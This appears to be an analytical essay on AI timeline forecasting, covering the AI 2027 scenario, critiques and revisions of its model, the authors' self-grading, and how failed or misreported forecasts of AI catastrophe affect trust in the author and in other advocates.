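The worst concerned the shape of a curve. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a version in which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes about 4.1 and the one after that about 3.6. However many doublings there are, the total time can't exceed

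4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, no matter how short it is at the start. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035.

The code for the forecasters' preferred version of the model ignored the curve it appeared to use, which was fitted to scores on the machine-learning research benchmark RE-Bench, and relied on dates the forecasters had entered themselves. They had also shared a graph comparing new AI models with a curve presented as the scenario's prediction, but the forecasting model hadn't produced that curve. To show how little the data could establish, titotal drew six curves that could each arguably fit it. Across the six, the predicted arrival of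 the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to ten years away to never.

Lifland and Kokotajlo responded well on the details. They paid the critic $500, dropped one of their arguments, and apologised for the graph. They still defended using judgement where data was missing, and pointed out that Lifland's updated model gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. At first they wrote that the critique wouldn't move their overall median significantly, but Lifland later edited this to say it plausibly would. In July he moved his median for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model and partly because of evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down.

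The critique showed that the model gave much weaker support for 2027 than its graphs suggested, though not that 2027 was the wrong year. Readers who had trusted the date because of the mathematics had good reason to trust it less, more so than readers who had relied on Kokotajlo's earlier record.

### "Somewhat slower"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". This was an ordinary revision, but Marcus wrote about it under the title *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* and described Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, as angry at having been misled. Marcus argued that the US had built its AI policy and much of its economy around a fantasy, and repeated an earlier charge that such scenarios serve as marketing for AI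 companies.

Marcus had some grounds for complaint. When the scenario came out, he had called it conceivable but very unlikely to happen as described, and he felt that the popular podcasts hadn't let him reply. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors had never been confident about 2027 either. Marcus also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that human-level AI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, but Kokotajlo's median of 2030 puts the odds close to even. Marcus stated flatly that it would not arrive in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. That claim is bolder than anything Kokotajlo had said about 2027, and it should face the same scrutiny when the date comes.

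### What the newspapers got wrong

A second round of bad publicity followed in January 2026, after the group released a new forecasting model. The *Irish Examiner*'s *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a *Guardian* story, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". An *Inc* article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), claimed he had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, almost everyone lives until 2030, and in one of the two endings they survive.

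Besides the confusion of mode and median described earlier, AI Futures Project complained about some articles that implied it was confident about 2027 and several that presented Lifland's forecast as Kokotajlo's. The new website showed results from Lifland's settings by default, with a note beside the graph explaining this. But journalists were mostly interested in Kokotajlo, so the group made his settings the default.

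Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, but by less than many readers would have thought. If "2028" means the middle of that year, his median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. Comparing his old mode with his new median would have given three and a half years. The table uses the same milestone throughout, which is AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

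| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

A table like this at the top of the post announcing the group's new model would have made it hard for a journalist on a deadline to compare the wrong numbers.

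### How the authors graded 2025

The first full grading appeared in February 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For the numerical predictions, the group estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario, rather than marking each one right or wrong. Its "pace of progress multiplier" is 1 if events are on schedule and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading AI company reaching a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, so on a simple count of months the pace was about a third of the scenario's.

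| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, compared with the April 2025 model | – | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| The same, compared with the graph first published | – | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

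A multiplier records how far off a prediction was, which a simple hit or miss does not. The top score on SWE-Bench Verified started at 72% and gained only 2.5 of the 13 points the scenario predicted, a much worse miss than the valuation arriving four months late. But scoring with a multiplier assumes that events are following roughly the scenario's path, only faster or slower, so it can't show whether they have taken a different one.

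The group reported two results for the time horizon, both from the same data. AI progress was on schedule compared with a central run of the model, but a third slower than the pace shown in the faulty graph that titotal had criticised. Most people had seen only the graph, so there is a good case for judging the group on it.

The overall score also depends on how the results are averaged. The AI Futures Project got 58–66% by averaging within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then across categories. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

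An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that all seven computing predictions are exactly on pace, and that the other eight, two in each of four categories, are moving at half pace. Counting every prediction equally gives

(7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 15 ≈ 73%

but counting every category equally gives

(1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 60%

The group preferred the second method because it considered computing power less informative than what AI can do with it. That seems reasonable, and the choice made its own scenario look worse. But the group explained the weighting only in a footnote to the results. If its preferred method had given the higher number, critics would have suspected the group of choosing it for that reason.

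The choice also affects the dates. In the scenario, takeoff runs through 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would start after 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and finish after 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

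The averaging method alone could move the start by 11 months. The group then pushed its own estimate back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly.

The grades for the story's non-numerical claims were softer. The group judged most of them to be on pace, with comments such as "this seems fairly accurate", and admitted that one was already true when the scenario came out. AI 2027 put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the group thought the real gap was zero to two months. A reader asked which company was supposed to be ahead and doubted that any single company was. The reader also gave a B or B-minus to the claim that companies would update their models "frequently", because the scenario never said how often that was. These complaints are minor, but the group had missed them in its own grading.

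In July the group revised the average from 65% to about 75%. By then, AI companies' revenue had overtaken the scenario's forecast. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90% of what AI 2027 had predicted.

### Earlier again

The forecasts had already started moving to earlier dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) subtitled their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Their main milestone was now the "automated coder", an AI so good at coding that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

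Most of their reasons were new data. METR had improved its measure, the latest models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every four months rather than five and a half. But one was a change of judgement. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, this change alone could account for about six months of his revision. Because the post listed the reasons separately, anyone who didn't share his impression of Opus 4.6 could add those months back.

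By August the group had found a second way to estimate the same date. It used the factor by which AI speeds up coding, where 1 means no speed-up, and assumed that the part above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current speed-up was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a speed-up of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the current speed-up were 4, as Anthropic staff had estimated in April, the same calculation would give September 2027.

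A third method used revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, and the authors wrote that they were somewhat more confident but still very uncertain. Kokotajlo's overall median for the automated coder was now November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. New evidence surprised all the authors within three months.

### The November reversal

On November 5, 2026, METR published the estimate mentioned earlier, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI was causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI (80% of a doubling, on a log scale, is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Their most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's from August, had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November.

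In February, AI's effect on research was one of the scenario's clearest failures. The group has since decided that its estimate of this effect for early 2025 was too high, and that AI reached the scenario's starting point only by the end of that year. The effect is now five months ahead of schedule. Grading the scenario's first nine months didn't reveal this, because AI 2027's central prediction was that progress would accelerate later. The group had at least warned in February that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to know whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

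When a result had less than a 4% chance under a model, a forecaster has to decide whether the model or the measurement is wrong. A forecaster might have been 80% sure that the August model was roughly right and 20% sure that AI was speeding up research much more than it implied. If an estimate as high as METR's had a 4% chance in the first case and a 40% chance in the second, the probability of the faster view rises from 20% to 71%. But if METR's method is noisy enough to produce such a high estimate 15% of the time even when the model is right, the probability rises only to 40%. The noise matters a great deal, because METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 times the historical pace.

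Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the recent pace in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and projected a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Another calculation, based on staff's own reports of how much AI helped them, gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their old model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. That last result deserves the least weight, because it comes from a small share of runs from a model that had just done badly, for reasons they couldn't settle on. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that there might be errors.

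Two weeks after METR's report, Tadepalli argued that people had changed their views too much. He had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but had become less comfortable with it. He argued that automating AI research may not lead to superintelligence, and he also had two main objections to crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

The first concerns experimental computing power, which researchers use to test ideas before training a full model. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will give them more computing power, so experimental compute has probably grown faster than usual at Anthropic. By one estimate, doubling its growth rate would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks this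 faster growth matters about as much as AI's help. If the two contributed equally to the doubled pace of progress and nothing else did, AI's share would be 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4 instead of 1.7.

His other objection is that the staff's own figures are implausible. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees had reported that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli had relied on a more modest sevenfold gain in his explainer. He later calculated that if the gain were really sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their staff, which by the same method implies a gain of only about 1.3 times.

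The OpenAI comparison is weaker than it looks. It is based on what researchers would sacrifice to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older but still useful model, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing. The point about experimental computing power is stronger. Tadepalli doesn't dispute that Anthropic is moving twice as fast, which is all the straight-line extrapolation needs. But a company can't keep increasing its computing power faster and faster for long, whereas better AI may continue to speed up its own improvement. If Tadepalli is right, the case for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 gets somewhat weaker, and the case for a runaway takeoff soon afterwards gets much weaker.

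Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, drew a similar distinction, though he changed his views more than Tadepalli did. He updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon, but only moderately towards AI progress then accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

The April 2025 model was still flawed, even though its dates look better now than they did a year ago. Its curve would have predicted roughly the same dates for an AI with a time horizon of a few nanoseconds. The corrections were right, even though they may turn out to have moved the dates in the wrong direction.

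### Who should grade, and how often

Forecasters can reasonably grade their own numerical predictions if they publish every one, as the AI Futures Project did in a spreadsheet. Before any results come in, they should state the averaging method and which graph or table counts as the forecast. Someone else, preferably a sceptic, should grade claims made in words. An outsider should also check any statistical model before publication. titotal checked AI 2027's model in their spare time, but the work would have been much more useful before almost a million people had visited the site.

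A fixed schedule protects forecasters from the suspicion that they revise only when it suits them. The group planned quarterly updates but published in April, August and November. Major news will sometimes justify an extra update. But forecasters can change their minds quickly, as Tadepalli did in less than three weeks, so anyone who rewrites everything within five days should call the new numbers provisional and give a date for a second look.

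Frequent revisions also show whether a forecaster is reacting too slowly. Kokotajlo moved his date later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026, then earlier three times. Each run suggests the first move was too small, though with so few revisions the pattern could be chance.

A forecaster who revises a forecast should show the old figure beside the new one, both from the same person and for the same milestone and statistic, so that the revision doesn't read as a retreat. The AI Futures Project made this comparison harder by changing its headline milestone from a superhuman coder to an automated coder and then to a superhuman AI researcher. Better definitions may justify such changes, but the forecaster should keep the old milestone in the comparison until that forecast is resolved.

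It also helps to lead with a probability for a fixed date. In early 2026 Kokotajlo still gave human-level AI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Leading with that estimate would have summarized his view accurately and made it much harder to turn into a story that the danger had passed.

Finally, each revision should say what evidence would change the forecast again. Kokotajlo's notice in April could have read: "My median for an automated coder was late 2029 and is now mid-2028. Up to six months of the change comes from my own judgement about Opus 4.6, and most of the rest comes from METR's data. If time horizons have not doubled at least twice by December, I will move back towards 2029." If he had later needed to move the date back, he could have shown that he had published the condition in advance.

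## Judging the damage a failed forecast does to other advocates

A failed forecast can damage trust in its author and in other advocates. Researchers have studied the loss of trust in the author many times, mostly with weather warnings and expert advice. The evidence on other advocates is mainly economic theory and a handful of cases, one of the clearest of which happened in November 2026.

### What a false alarm costs the person who raises it

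In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students did a computer task in which they saw the forecast temperature on each of 60 nights and decided whether to salt a town's roads for $1,000. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they lost $5,000, so salting made sense when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most students also got advice from a computer program, and the researchers varied how readily it advised salting.

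| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salting | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes missed (out of 18) | Students' trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.29 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.42 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.69 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.57 |

Trust was higher when false alarms were rarer. The researchers called this the first evidence of a cry-wolf effect from a controlled experiment on weather decisions, but InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the effect was only moderate. Raising the threshold from 10% to 40% cut the false-alarm rate by 15 percentage points, but the program then missed 11 of the 18 freezes. Similarly, an advocate who stays quiet until almost certain raises fewer false alarms but fails to warn of more real dangers.

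Showing students the probability of freezing alongside the advice worked better. They made better decisions, trusted the forecasts more and followed the advice more often. In an earlier version of the task, the experimenters instead told some students that the program would sometimes advise salting on nights when it didn't freeze, but that following it would still leave them better off in the long run. This explanation made no detectable difference to trust or decisions. So announcing that two forecasts in ten will probably miss is unlikely to protect an advocate much by itself. Giving a probability with each forecast is likely to help more.

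Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence comes from tornado warnings. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. A one-standard-deviation rise in an area's share of false alarms was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries, other things being equal.

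Later research hasn't consistently confirmed this. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) analysed four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern US. The share of false warnings in a person's county didn't predict whether they had taken shelter or other precautions. On average, people guessed that share was 39%, when the true average for their counties was about 87%, and people in counties with more false alarms didn't guess higher. After a false alarm, many felt relieved, and 58% said they would be more likely to follow the next warning, while 38% said they would second-guess it.

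These are self-reports, and people may describe their behaviour as better than it was. Death counts are more reliable, but a regression can't show that people died because they had stopped believing warnings. An earlier survey of 804 people, which Lim and colleagues discuss, found less protective action in counties with more false alarms, even though people there didn't perceive more of them. Some disaster researchers regard "warning fatigue" as a myth, according to *Deaf Ears*, a study of Australian bushfire warnings. On balance, false alarms probably do reduce trust, but by less than the fable suggests.

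US forecasters have nevertheless tried to issue fewer false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* states the downside in its headline, which also leaves open whether the change is saving lives.

Comparing AI forecasts to tornado warnings probably understates the damage a failed AI forecast does. People can heed a tornado warning by spending a few minutes in the basement, and nobody profits from persuading them to ignore it. To act on an AI warning, a government may have to restrict a rich industry, whose supporters have good reason to publicise every false alarm.

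### How sure the forecaster sounded

Confidence makes advisers more credible until people find out they were wrong. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney and colleagues, 2007) describes two experiments in which people judged witnesses, some of whom had made a mistake. The mistake hurt witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about that point than when they had been unsure. Afterwards, the less confident witness could seem more credible than the confident one.

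Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found the same pattern with advisers in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), but only when people could see how accurate the advice had been. When that information was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. The most confident advisers' records are the most worth checking, but people were less interested in buying them.

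Advisers can keep their appeal even after their overconfidence is exposed, if they never stated it as a claim. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney and colleagues compared advisers who expressed overconfidence in words with advisers who expressed it through their manner. Once people learned how the advisers had performed, they judged the first group more harshly than cautious advisers, but still preferred the second group to cautious ones. This gives advocates an unfortunate incentive to sound alarmed without predicting anything.

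These experiments suggest that the penalty a forecaster faces for a miss depends mostly on the stated probability. The penalty should be much smaller for a miss at 60% than for one at 95%, provided that listeners remember which probability the forecaster gave.

### How blame spreads

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), the economist Jean Tirole modelled how one person's conduct affects a group's reputation. In the model, some members are always honest, some always cheat, and others do whichever benefits them more. Employers deciding whether to trust a member with valuable work see only part of that member's record, so they also rely on what they know about the group.

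The damage can sustain itself. Suppose a minister meets only advocates who seem at least 70% likely to be careful forecasters. The minister thinks 80% of AI safety advocates are careful, so a newcomer without a record gets a meeting. After a few embarrassing misses, the minister lowers that estimate to 60% and stops meeting newcomers. A careful newcomer then has no chance to demonstrate that care, and little reason to put in the work it takes. If enough advocates stop being careful, the minister's lower estimate becomes accurate. Tirole showed that new members of a group can suffer in this way for their predecessors' bad behavior long after those predecessors have left.

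The model fits forecasting imperfectly, because someone whose honest 80% forecast fails hasn't cheated. But a listener who hears only that the forecast failed can't tell an unlucky forecaster from a careless one. Nobody seems to have measured how much this happens among AI advocates. Still, in the model, the problem gets worse when listeners don't know individual advocates' records. If the minister could look up each advocate's forecasts in five minutes, the group's reputation would matter much less.

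### Why a movement can't avoid misses

Imagine that 20 advocates each publish one forecast, that each forecast has a 20% chance of missing, and that they are independent. The chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

Greater caution barely helps. If each forecast had only a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one miss would still be 88%. To reduce that to 50%, each advocate would have to be almost 97% sure, and forecasts that safe would rarely distinguish their views from anyone else's.

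A movement can therefore affect only how typical its misses look. On average, four of its 20 forecasts will miss. If newspapers cover all four misses but only two of the 16 hits, their readers will see a group that is wrong two times out of three. Publishing the full list lets readers see that the group is wrong one time in five, as its members said it would be.

In practice, most of the forecasts would depend on the pace of AI progress. With the earlier figures for fast and slow progress, the chance that all 20 advocates are right rises from about 1% to 29%, but the chance that at least half are wrong rises from 0.3% to about 20%. One miss in 20 is easy to explain as bad luck, but sixteen in the same year would make the movement look mistaken, which would be partly fair.

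### The charge of crying wolf

In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Some people in AI safety worried at the time that the statement would look silly by 2028 if AI had brought benefits and ordinary harms but no catastrophe, just as the real danger was growing. Others replied that AI would be doing such impressive things by then that nobody would laugh. The second group has been right about AI's abilities, but critics have kept calling the statement silly because their objection is about the lack of catastrophic harm.

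In December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose told a panel that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", since companies kept releasing new systems and the world hadn't ended. The charge was much angrier by October 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, complained that such people had been predicting mass unemployment and unimaginable risks for years and that "None of that has come to pass."

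Jones's targets included Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had given AI about a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. That forecast was a month old, so it couldn't have failed. Jones also grouped AI researchers with Bill Gates, who said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, Mark Zuckerberg on the metaverse and Elon Musk on Mars. None of those forecasts came from people warning about AI catastrophe. Yet the loss of trust had spread to Jones, a potential ally who doesn't oppose regulation and thinks AI could pose serious risks by helping to build bioweapons or attack infrastructure.

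Defenders of AI safety reply that few of the early alarms were actually false. The open letter of March 2023 asking for a six-month pause gave no date for a disaster, and nor did the statement on extinction. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in five to 20 years, so that forecast can't fail until 2043. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misinformation and similar misuse, not of catastrophe. Around the start of 2025, a supporter of AI safety asked Twitter users for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since failed, and got none that met a strict standard. (Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of them were probably sympathetic.)

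This defence is mostly right, but Yudkowsky's early forecast of extinction from nanotechnology did fail, and some policy proposals look excessive in hindsight. In 2023 a nonprofit called The Future Society wanted outside audits and strict security for AI models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations, although Meta had already released one above that threshold for anyone to download. Many listeners won't distinguish a call for caution from a forecast, but an advocate can help by saying how likely the feared harm is.

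Scott Alexander's reply, in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, applies even if people have warned many times. He imagines a doctor who tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an untested drug. The patient takes it and is fine, then ignores further warnings against 250 mg and 500 mg and is fine both times. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had warned each time only that the next dose might be dangerous, so surviving the earlier doses didn't prove the doctor wrong.

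He gives the arithmetic for a similar case. Suppose that under one theory, each new shipment of weapons to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking Russia into using a nuclear weapon, and under a rival theory it has no chance. Three shipments without a nuclear attack had a probability of 0.98³ ≈ 94% under the first theory and 100% under the second. Someone who began at 50–50 should move only to 48.5% for the first theory and 51.5% for the second.

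Alexander accepts two limits. The argument works for dangers that grow, such as a rising dose, but not for predictions before every election that the winner will become a dictator. And people should quickly lose trust in a warner who said 98%. A third limit is that small updates add up. After 20 warnings at 2% each, none of which came true, the listener who started at 50–50 should be at about 40–60. AI companies release major models often enough for this to matter, so anyone who warns about each one should expect to lose some trust and say so.

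For AI, the argument also depends on more capable systems being more dangerous, which some critics deny. Settling that dispute requires evidence about how AI systems behave as they improve, and years without a disaster can't settle it alone.

### The claims of November 2026

Several well-known researchers made unusually alarming forecasts in November 2026, after METR reported on faster progress at Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote on Twitter that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally, because they were "dead or enslaved" or had suffered collateral damage, for example from bioweapons or major wars.

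Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. On November 10, he told an audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. According to Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, he also said that the field's path over the last three to six months had been "extremely alarming". *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026) reports the figures he gave at first. He later gave more precise figures in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

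| Who | When | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | September | Catastrophic loss of human control within one year | 4% |
| Christiano | September | The same within three years | 15% |
| Christiano | November | AI takeover within one year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Christiano | November | Superintelligence within one year, if developers don't slow down | About 1 in 3 |
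| Shlegeris | November | AI misalignment stops people living normally within one year | "maybe 20%" |

By the forecasters' own numbers, each of these is more likely than not to pass without the event. The table below shows how much a year without the event should count against a forecaster at each level of risk, compared with a critic who said 1%. The last column is for a listener who was initially undecided between the two.

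| Warner's probability | Likelihood ratio if nothing happens | Listener's confidence in the warner's view afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.96 ÷ 0.99 = 0.97 | 49% |
| 10% | 0.90 ÷ 0.99 = 0.91 | 48% |
| 20% | 0.80 ÷ 0.99 = 0.81 | 45% |
| 90% | 0.10 ÷ 0.99 = 0.10 | 9% |

A quiet year would therefore be weak evidence against Shlegeris, but if he repeated the forecast every year, five quiet years would reduce the listener's confidence to 26%. Christiano's forecast about superintelligence won't count against him at all if developers slow down.

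A 20% warning can also be worth heeding even though it will usually look like a false alarm. In LeClerc and Joslyn's task, a town that salted only on nights with a 20% chance of freezing would salt unnecessarily four times out of five and still break even. If a disaster would cost far more than five times as much as the precautions, a much lower probability would justify them.

Most listeners won't do this calculation in November 2027. They will remember that somebody said they might be dead by now. If they treat that as a prediction with 90% confidence, they will drop from 50% to 9% instead of to 45%. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a 2026 paper on volcano warnings, warns of the same mistake. People are most likely to stop complying when they see alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, so the paper suggests presenting alerts as signs of elevated risk.

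Shlegeris's wording will make the argument harder to settle. It's unclear whether a cyberattack that closed the banks for a week would count, or how anyone would decide whether misalignment had caused a war. He could still add resolution criteria and state the probability he expects to give in November 2027 if nothing has happened.

Two articles have already attributed the forecast to the wrong person. Dellinger's article, published by Gizmodo on November 12, quoted both Shlegeris and Christiano and attributed their words correctly. Four days later, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) cited Gizmodo but presented Shlegeris's sentence with the 20% figure as part of Christiano's lecture. The next day, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal repeated the error in *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026). Christiano's own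 figure for a takeover within a year was about half as high.

Wilkins made a second change that may do more harm. In Wilkins's version, Christiano warned that AI accidents would become the most likely cause of death "in a matter of months". Christiano's actual sentence had no date, and the most likely of many causes of death can still have a probability well below 50%. By the end of 2027, critics could mark him wrong on two forecasts he never made.

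### Keeping one person's miss from discrediting everyone

Advocates can make clear that they speak only for themselves. Christiano did so, and said that he wasn't reporting the board's views (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). But that article's headline, like those of Dellinger, Gibbs, Wilkins and 24 Kanal, called him an OpenAI board member without naming him. A job title evidently gets more attention than a disclaimer. Anyone in a prominent post should assume that the public will hold the institution responsible, and agree in advance with colleagues how to respond.

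Speaking for oneself works better when an advocate keeps a public page listing all their forecasts, each with its date and probability. With such a page, a journalist could have found Christiano's real number in a minute. The page would also make individual records better known, and Tirole's model depends on people not knowing them well. It won't stop every error, so advocates should ask for corrections quickly, before other outlets copy the mistake.

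Publishing the spread of views addresses the group's reputation more directly. In an invented example, 20 researchers publish their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2027 in one document, with a median of 4% and a range from 0.1% to 20%. If nothing happens, nobody who has seen the document can fairly say that AI safety researchers predicted a catastrophe by then. However, newspapers may quote only the 20%, and a minister who wants to do nothing may quote only the 0.1%. Putting the median first and naming the person behind each number would limit both problems.

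Precise numbers and careful language help protect advocates after a failed forecast, but can make them less convincing beforehand. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, accepts that the researchers are sincere but finds it strange that they discuss possible extinction in such dry, careful terms. Wennerberg argues that most people who believed it would be out of their minds with worry. Protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates are at least easy to believe. Dellinger raises the opposite suspicion, that urgency helps nonprofits raise money. No tone will satisfy both critics, so the best compromise may be to give a probability and say plainly how the forecaster feels about it.

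Wennerberg's post also groups Shlegeris, Hubinger, the AI Futures Project and the protest group Stop AI as "prophets of doom". Shlegeris gave 20% within a year and Hubinger more than 10% within a decade, which are very different forecasts. Outsiders won't learn about such differences unless the forecasters point them out.

The best time to disagree publicly with another advocate's forecast is before the result is known. Mowshowitz published his disagreement with the AI Futures Project eight days after it forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He agreed that timelines should shorten, but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He wrote that a good plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives that year. He still thought it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity could lose control of its future during 2027. If superintelligence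 doesn't arrive that year, he can point to a dated post, while someone who first expresses doubts in January 2028 will look as if they are abandoning a colleague.

Early dissent also makes it less likely that advocates will all repeat one respected colleague's date and be wrong together. But they shouldn't invent disagreements for protection, because listeners learn nothing from a group whose forecasts cover every outcome.

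Dissent does help opponents, who may present any disagreement about dates as doubt about the danger. After AI 2027, Marcus used its lead author's later date to attack American AI policy, and critics brought up Ehrlich's lost wager on metals in arguments about climate change. The dissenter can make this harder by separating the argument from the date. Christiano's views suit this approach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016, apart from the timing. A colleague who shares his concerns but not his timing could write: "I think Christiano is right about how we could lose control of AI. He puts the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, and I put it at 2%. If it hasn't happened by November 2027, that will be weak evidence about which of us judged the timing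 better, and even weaker evidence about whether the danger is real."

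## Deciding what to withhold because forecasts can advertise progress

A forecast that comes true can also do harm, by advertising AI to investors, rival companies and governments. Advocates who worry about this can keep some forecasts secret for a time, or predict something other than what AI will be able to do. Both options have drawbacks, so whether to use them depends on how large the danger is.

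### How a forecast could speed up AI

The most common complaint is that forecasts help AI companies raise money. Marcus called scenarios like AI 2027 "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which benefit if investors believe that human-level AI is imminent. He thought the companies benefited even more when outsiders with a talent for science fiction told the story, because this drew attention away from flaws in the companies' own claims.

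There is little direct evidence that forecasts attract investment in AI. Nobody seems to have traced an investment in an AI company to an outsider's forecast, whereas products clearly attract money. A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* wrote that ChatGPT had brought in billions from people who would otherwise never have looked into AI. Investors can now also see the companies' fast-growing revenue, so a scenario adds little, though it might have added more when the companies had almost no revenue.

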